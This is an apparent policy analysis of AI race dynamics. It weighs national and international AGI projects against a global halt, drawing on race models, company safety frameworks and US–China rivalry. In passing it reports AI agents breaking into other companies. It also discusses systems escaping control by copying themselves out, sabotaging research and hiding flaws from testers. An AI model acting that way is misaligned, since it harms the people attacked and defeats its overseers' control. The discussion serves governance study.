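An American regulator could make every American developer wait, but it would have no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba. Some people who favor state control therefore want it only as part of an agreement between governments. They accept that companies cannot slow down by themselves and that only a state can make them. But they expect a state acting alone to race against other states, much as the companies race now.

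A national project like the one Aschenbrenner proposes would exist to beat China, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear it. They could speed up their own work or try to sabotage the American project, and either response would put the American project's director under more pressure to hurry.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that it would hardly matter which country won the race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a superintelligence built by either the United States or China would probably escape control.

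A lead could still allow some time for safety work, but perhaps not enough. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes rough estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer in another country might catch up in a couple of years. Solving alignment could take decades. On these figures, even a very cautious director of a national project could not wait long enough.

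An agreement that covered nearly every country could provide the time, and only governments could enforce one, since companies cannot inspect foreign data centers or impose sanctions. Each country would also need some confidence that the others were complying. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that trust between states is the real obstacle to stopping the race.

### Four scenarios and their risks

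Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI.

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and at some point they use them. Frontier development resumes only when researchers have good reason to think it is safe.
- **US National Project:** The American government takes over domestic development, keeps the technology from other countries and races to superintelligence, probably by using AI to do the research. It then uses its decisive strategic advantage to shut down rival projects.
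- **Light-Touch:** Much as today, company executives decide what to train, though the government may help them to protect their model weights.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** The United States and China each keep the other's AI weak by threatening to hack, corrupt or even bomb its projects. Each has to see what the other is building and be able to stop it in time, so security must be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies.

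They rate each scenario on four risks. "Lock-in" here means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

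On these ratings, moving from light regulation to a national project reduces misuse, because fewer people can get dangerous models, but it does not reduce loss of control, and it makes war and lock-in more likely. The main reason is speed. Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail, and preventing one can make another more likely. For example, if the project moves faster to stay ahead of China, it has less time to notice that its systems are misaligned.

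The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, not the output of a model or based on probability estimates, and a three-step scale can give very different risks the same rating. If a national project cut the chance of losing control from 60 percent to 40 percent, both figures might still count as high. Barnett and Scher grant that centralizing development could lengthen the American lead and leave fewer developers who would need to be stopped. They also think a national project that recognized the danger could switch to enforcing a halt.

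The comparison also somewhat favors a halt, because the low ratings seem to assume that governments agree on one and enforce it. Barnett and Scher treat the difficulty of doing so as a separate drawback that does not affect the ratings. A government choosing a policy would have to consider that it might spend years seeking an agreement and fail to get one.

### The off switch

Barnett and Scher define an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They admit that a halt lacks enough political support, so they mainly ask governments to prepare for one. Governments that disagree about the danger of misaligned AI could still want a way to stop terrorists from using a model, or to shut down a system that had escaped.

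The technical part depends mostly on the specialized chips that frontier training needs by the thousand and only a few factories can make. Governments could record where the chips are and monitor their use. They would also need laws that let them stop a project, and someone with the authority to give the order. Barnett and Scher suggest that a basic version of this system could cover only the United States at first. If the United States paused its own developers, it would gain a little time for negotiations and show other countries that it was willing to make sacrifices for safety.

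They expect a halt to have up to three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. Governments would then pause dangerous work for months or years while they built a more durable system of controls. A moratorium under that system could last for decades.

The MIRI draft treaty gives an idea of what this would involve. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, released in early 2025. People could go on using existing models, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about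 $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

A limit on computing power would not be enough for long, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years.

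For this reason the treaty would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence. The group thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. In one respect the ban would give the state more control than nationalization would, because a government could forbid a university professor to work on a better training algorithm even if it owned no AI company.

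### An international project to build AGI

Forethought's note of January 2026 proposes that several governments together build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The plan's two main aims are to give one project a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a short time, and to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. With a monopoly, the project could slow down while AI was improving fastest, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable.

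The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. They would invite other countries to join, including China. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would hire one or more companies to do the work and would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's threshold.

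Votes would depend on equity, as they did in Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that follow the rules would have 10 percent reserved for them. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would require a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

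These rules may restrain the United States less than they seem. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and shares without votes did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only the founders' consent for a major decision, a requirement that the draft treaty attached to the note leaves out. The draft's list of major decisions also does not include starting a training run, although two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general safety policy.

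The physical safeguards are stronger. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

Forethought thinks the United States might accept all this because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on advanced chips. The other countries could also threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need. Forethought concedes that many of these threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but suggests that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close.

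The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get well ahead of everyone else. People who want AI development to slow down may dislike this, because AGI would arrive sooner. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival in exchange for giving the project more freedom to stop and start. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead and using it for safety, with more countries in the coalition. If China refused to join, the coalition would still be racing against it.

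The note describes itself as unfinished and says some of its details are almost certainly wrong. It acknowledges that the founders would represent only a small part of humanity, and that an international project might be more bureaucratic than a national one, and so more likely to fall behind or make dangerous mistakes. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the writer admits to being more hesitant about the whole idea than before, partly because they increasingly expect ordinary commercial incentives to lead companies to solve alignment.

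### Delay, cheating and unchecked power

Agreements of this kind usually take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Talks on AI between the United States and China have barely begun. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). But in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Mistrust and accusations that China has stolen American AI make progress harder (Lim and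 Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Scher and colleagues reply that governments can proceed in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and that a finished draft will save time if leaders suddenly become alarmed. Forethought would start with a small group of countries because small groups agree faster. These are sensible ways to prepare, but MIRI also wants governments to act before AI can do much of the research on its successors. A gradual process might not finish by then, so the plan probably depends on a shock that makes leaders hurry.

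Countries might also cheat. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for a halt, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their plan would not rely on either country's declarations. Intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored ones, and both countries could carry out their own checks.

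Inspections would be less useful against a country that openly left the agreement, since it would still have its chips and might be able to train a dangerous model quickly. The group relies on other countries' willingness to impose sanctions and, if those fail, to disrupt the project. At that point the halt would closely resemble the sabotage scenario, for which Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

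A global authority over AI could itself become oppressive, and the people under it would have no rival power to turn to. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would give the authority narrow powers and require several countries to share control of it. Under their treaty, there would also be no superintelligence to seize.

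Forethought cannot give that last answer, because its project would build one. It relies instead on the members' fear of one another and on the hope that most democratic leaders do not want to be dictators. The kill switches would let the other founders stop the United States from taking over the data centers, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept them. As a fallback, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own share if another country broke the agreement. If the United States owned half the chips, it could then keep using them even after its partners had destroyed all of theirs.

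## Would one project end the race between companies?

Supporters of a single project assume that developers would be more careful if they had no domestic rivals. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this assumption into a short mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. All the teams want to avoid a disaster and know how much risk they are taking.

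### How a close rival lowers safety

Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

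Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The follower then has two options:

- If it stays behind, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, it can expect slightly less than *s* − *D*.

The follower benefits from overtaking when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is more than 1) and still win. If it takes any more precautions, the follower has a reason to overtake it.

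With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.2 raises safety to 0.4, and the leader chooses complete safety, a level of 1, only when its lead reaches 0.5. A lone team also chooses complete safety, because no one can overtake it.

Teams that fear a disaster could still come to accept an 80 percent chance of one through a series of small cuts to safety. Suppose both begin at full safety. The leader would win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could get nearly 0.9 by cutting its safety to just under 0.9 and winning. The leader would then cut its own safety a little to retake the lead, and the two would keep cutting in turn until the leader reached 0.2. At that point the leader could expect only 0.2 and the follower 0.1. Both would have been much better off if somebody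 had kept them at full safety, which is the argument for giving a government authority over both.

### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, and extra teams tend to shrink that lead. Armstrong and his coauthors assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means capability matters a lot compared with precautions, so a team gains little by skimping on them. If *µ* and *e* are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent with five teams and 67 percent with two. On these numbers, merging five developers into two would help only a little, and most of the benefit would come from merging the last two into one.

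The paper's more surprising result is that knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety that it would not otherwise have. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller, where *n* is the number of teams. With *µ* and *e* at 1 again, the chance of disaster is 80 percent for five teams and 50 percent for two, both lower than when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

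The rule about extra teams reverses when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Adding teams then reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk usually rises when teams know more about each other's progress, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be open. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes agreements between teams harder,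 and Pachocki published the figures to help bring about an agreement. Openness could therefore be necessary for stopping the race even if it is harmful while companies are racing.

### What the result depends on

In the model, a lone team chooses full safety partly because it loses nothing by waiting. The director of a real project would have a budget to defend and a president who wanted results before the next election, even without a foreign rival. The model also assumes that any team can achieve full safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a lone team could devote all its time to precautions and still fail.

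The model also leaves out the time that safety research takes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. If a developer became cautious late in a race, the research it needed might not exist. In this respect, the danger could be greater than the model implies.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and this assumption has the opposite effect. Suppose instead that a failure hurts only the developer responsible, so that in the two-team example the follower gets 0.5 whenever the leader wins, even if the leader's AI fails. The follower would then overtake only if it could win with a safety level above 0.5, so a leader with a lead of 0.1 could stay ahead with a safety level of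 0.6 instead of 0.2. Companies may therefore be much more careful about failures that would ruin them alone than about a catastrophe that would ruin everyone.

A newer model includes both the time that safety research takes and the money a company makes by being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers companies moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A company that goes more slowly reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also has more months in which something could go wrong, and it is less likely to win the market.

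In Gan's baseline there are three companies. A company that hurries keeps all of the commercial advantage but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (a running total of the monthly risk) by at least 0.083. If the three companies set a single pace to maximize their combined value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much. The results are:

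| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One pace for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

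A single government project with the same goals as the companies would choose the same pace they would if they set it together. Merging three developers into two helps much less than ending the rivalry completely. But most of the benefit comes from a delay of more than four years. A government project that could delay by only one year would still have almost an even chance of causing a catastrophe.

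Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the commercial reward for speed so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore cannot show that commercial rivalry makes real companies move as fast as they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no reward for speed in the model would make companies spend exactly half their computing power this way.

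The model does support the claim that one company achieves little by slowing down alone, because the others slow only part of the way or not at all. It also suggests that companies would undo some of the benefit of better safety work. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but the companies would also raise their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

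### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers have published frameworks that describe which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several contain exceptions for companies whose rivals are less careful, as one might expect if rivalry lowers safety. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen frameworks measure risk partly by comparison with other developers' models. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

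In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would first have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September. Meta's highest risk category covers only models that enable a harm that would not occur without that particular model.

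The argument for these exceptions is sensible. If anyone can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, a company may not make the world much safer by restricting its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is often true. Accidents become more common as more people use unsafe models, and two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. Companies also know little about one another's safeguards, so one may lower its own because it wrongly believes a rival's are weak. Others may then follow, all at once or in steps too small for anyone to notice. The two teams in the model go from full safety to 0.2 in nearly the same way.

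An exception in a policy does not prove that a company has used it, though. In October 2025, none of the frameworks listed the fear of losing business as a reason. The best documentary evidence came from Anthropic four months later.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

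In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic says it will delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The delay will last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leader in the 2013 model behaves similarly, taking precautions only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

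Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks that blaming competitive pressure, as the Wall Street Journal did, is oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid and could not say in detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. A company without competitors might also have rewritten the policy, but it would have had less reason to make its caution depend on being ahead.

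Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies follow their frameworks at all. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, the company replied that the wording was ambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. Even if the critics were right, they could not easily show that OpenAI was reacting to a rival rather than being careless.

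### Restraint at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions since August 2026 are harder to reconcile with the model. OpenAI had close rivals, so under the model it should have taken few precautions. Instead, it announced on 7 August that its forthcoming AI model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any AI model with such abilities, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

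Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in response to the July breach, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

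These cases are good evidence that rivalry does not drive safety down to almost nothing, but weaker evidence that rivalry does not matter. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes an essay in which the company describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants common rules for everyone, which it would need less if holding back did it little harm.

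OpenAI was also under pressure from people other than its competitors. TechSpot points out that the August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and others. Failures of this kind hurt the developer responsible much more than its rivals, and in that situation the modified model gives a safety level of 0.6. Customers are also unlikely to want agents that break into other companies, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem. It would have less commercial reason to spend two years on a danger that no customer had noticed.

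### When competition rewards safety

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought argues that competition can also produce "races to the top". Developers can look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would have none of these incentives. This is one reason Forethought is unsure how much a merger would reduce racing.

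Williams and colleagues add that a company with a good safety record may find it easier to attract customers, business partners and talented staff. It may also have more influence over future regulations, because it will already have tried the measures that officials are considering.

Anthropic's policy even includes a modest race to the top. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it might not delay a model to do so. If every competitor with a highly capable frontier model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own models until it is at least as careful as they are. One careful company could therefore make others more careful, but only with safeguards that cost little or that everyone else already has.

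Customers can probably reward some kinds of safety much better than others. A bank that uses an AI agent will notice if the agent leaks account details, and it can switch to a competitor. It cannot tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would sabotage its developer's research if it had the chance. Some of the most serious risks also arise inside the developer, before it has a product that customers could refuse. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable while leaving too little time for work on preventing loss of control. Forethought's argument is a good reason not to blame every safety problem on rivalry, but it gives little reason to expect competing companies to take the slow and expensive precautions that a single project would be set up to take.

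### Rival teams in one organisation

Forethought also warns that teams could race inside a single project. They might compete for computing power, for promotion, or to have their own design used in the next model. If the government merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many staff would still be loyal to their former employers and have strong opinions about whose methods were best.

These rivalries would probably be milder than the ones between companies. A researcher whose design loses still has a job and may get to work on the winning one, whereas a company that loses may go bankrupt. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and in their model even a partial reduction would help. If a merger cut enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 0.1, a team with a lead of 0.1 could choose full safety instead of a safety level of 0.2. But a team with a lead of only 0.02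 would choose a level of 0.2 even after the merger. Teams that know one another's work well may often be that close.

A project could reduce the problem further by making all its teams build on the same results. Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace they would choose together if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Companies have reasons not to publish, but the director of a single project could order its teams to share their research. Security might limit this sharing, because a government would probably want each team to know as little as possible about the others' work to protect model weights and research from spies. Separate, secretive teams are more likely to treat one another as competitors.

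The director could also forbid teams from starting large training runs without permission. This rule would work better than a promise between companies, since the director could check the computers and dismiss anyone who cheated. The rule would work less well if the director also wanted the fastest team to win.

Google's 2023 merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, is a partial precedent. The two had sometimes competed for computing power and staff, and internal records might show whether their researchers spent more time on safety after the merger. But Google merged them largely to compete better with OpenAI, so any benefit from reduced internal rivalry could be hard to separate from the effect of stronger competition with other companies.

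### How to measure the effect

Rivalry probably lowers safety, given what Anthropic and OpenAI have written about it, but nobody knows by how much. The most useful evidence would be in developers' internal records. Investigators would need to know when each model finished training, how long each safety test took, which planned tests the company skipped and who decided to skip them. They could then compare models a company released soon after a rival's launch with models it released under less pressure. They would have to allow for differences between the models, because a company ought to test a more dangerous one for longer anyway.

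How companies behave when they are well ahead would also help answer this question. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that the risk is contained. If it did not delay in that position, competition could hardly be the main obstacle to caution, and a merger might achieve little. A long delay would be strong evidence that competition is the main obstacle, particularly if the company ended it as soon as a competitor caught up.

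Economists could use sales records to estimate how much a head start helps a company, by measuring how quickly customers switch developers when a better model appears and how many later switch back. In Gan's baseline, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the market, instead of one in three. If being early mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent, and if it mattered twice as much, the chance would rise to 81 percent.

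The safety a developer gains from an extra month is the hardest thing to measure. In Gan's model, if developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a single project would have no reason to wait. A developer could test the value of extra time by giving its safety researchers three more months with an AI system that had already passed the usual checks, and counting the serious flaws they found. Finding many would show that the time was valuable, but finding few would be harder to interpret, because the system might be good at hiding its flaws.

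## Would the race move to the United States and China?

If the American developers merged, they would still have Chinese competitors. In the 2013 race model, a leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by its rival's enmity. A leader with several rivals has to meet this condition for each of them, so the lowest of these limits is the highest safety level it can choose and still stay ahead.

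Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its nearest domestic rival, whose enmity is 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of China, whose enmity is 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, and the example treats China as a single team.

| Situation | Ceiling set by the nearest company | Ceiling set by China | Resulting safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
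| After the merger, if China does not react | None | 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After the merger, if it alarms China | None | 0.15 / 1 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

If China does not react, the merger doubles the safety level. But if Chinese leaders come to see an American victory as no better than a disaster, and work hard enough to halve the lead, the project will be less safe than the companies were.

In general, a merger makes the leader safer if China's ceiling after the merger is higher than the lowest ceiling before it. In this example, the merged project would be safer than the companies even at full enmity, as long as its lead stayed above 0.2. But if China was already the closest rival, removing the domestic rivals would not by itself make the leader safer.

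An American project's safety depends on the follower's enmity, which here means how bad Chinese leaders think it would be to lose. Halving that enmity would help as much as doubling the American lead. Credible promises to share the benefits could therefore make the project safer, and talk of domination could make it more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of such talk from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

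### What a merger would do to the lead

A merged project could pool the computing power now divided among about five American companies. Forethought thinks this would probably speed up American work, which could make the race less intense by giving the project more time to pause later. But one large project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies and try fewer new ideas.

China might also merge its developers, perhaps more quickly than the United States. If five equal American companies combined and China did nothing, the ratio of the largest American developer's computing power to the largest Chinese developer's would increase fivefold. If four equal Chinese companies also combined, the ratio would increase by only 25 percent. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

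Forethought's best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify, but it says this could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to speed up much or if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly.

Even with a longer lead, a project set up to beat China might not slow down. This motive is clearest in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the news site MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The recommendation does not require the program to be careful.

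Congress has not created such a program, and one advisory body's wishes do not show what the government would do. But Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation of AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that most American politicians want a general technological advantage, which does not require a race to superintelligence. A merger could make it harder to keep those two aims separate, because the project would need a single goal that Congress was willing to fund.

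In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the ability to stop development matters because much of AI safety research tests whether a model is deceptive or has dangerous abilities. Those tests are of little use if nobody can halt development when the results are bad.

### Protecting the weights

A theft of model weights could eliminate the lead almost immediately, and the available evidence supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies' defenses are too weak to prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a RAND framework with five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

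A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. Forethought expects the project's weights to be harder to steal, but it also expects China to try harder and sooner. If the project became very large, its extra staff and buildings could give spies more ways in. Forethought therefore thinks a single project is more likely to protect the weights from less capable thieves than from China. The government could also require strong security at several separate companies, which would have a strong commercial reason to comply if they could not operate otherwise.

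A merger might protect better against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The competitor may need only an ordinary customer account. Companies that sell access to their best models can make distillation harder but cannot easily prevent it. A government project that kept its best model to itself could prevent it, but would also deny the public the model's benefits.

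Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up with an American project by spying on it, and may attack if security prevents that. The Soviet Union obtained important information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Stricter security might drive away good researchers, and concentrating the project in a few guarded sites would make it an easier military target.

This dilemma is a little oversimplified, because China could know what a project was doing without having its weights. An American government might guard the weights closely while letting China see how many chips the project had and when it planned to use them. That could reassure Chinese leaders that no sudden breakthrough was coming. But it could also show them that they were close enough to catch up, which makes both sides less careful in the race model.

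### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman address their main argument to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These people assume that the first country to have superintelligence could overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would be extremely dangerous if they were true.

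The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have reason to attack the data centers before the project finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike and hope that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

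- China does not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race against it.
- The United States hides its progress, which would be hard with huge data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the one ahead. This is fairly weak evidence, since people playing a game may be more willing to start a war than real leaders.

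The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions should make them more worried about it, though they do not estimate how likely it is. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene in time, so the first superintelligence would probably give its owner total superiority only if AI improved extremely quickly. Researchers would then have very little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped. A third danger is that whoever controlled the AI could use it to end democracy at home.

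Someone who thinks superintelligence would be very useful but not decisive can reject this argument. They would still want the United States to be ahead, but would have less reason to think coming second would be fatal. It is hard to believe both that losing the race would end American independence and that winning it would be reasonably safe.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing depends on four assumptions:

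1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Controlling it while others do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing or probably will.

They doubt the second and fourth most. A country with AGI might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and rivals could stop it from getting that far ahead by stealing its models or sabotaging its work. They add that military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture even with excellent designs.

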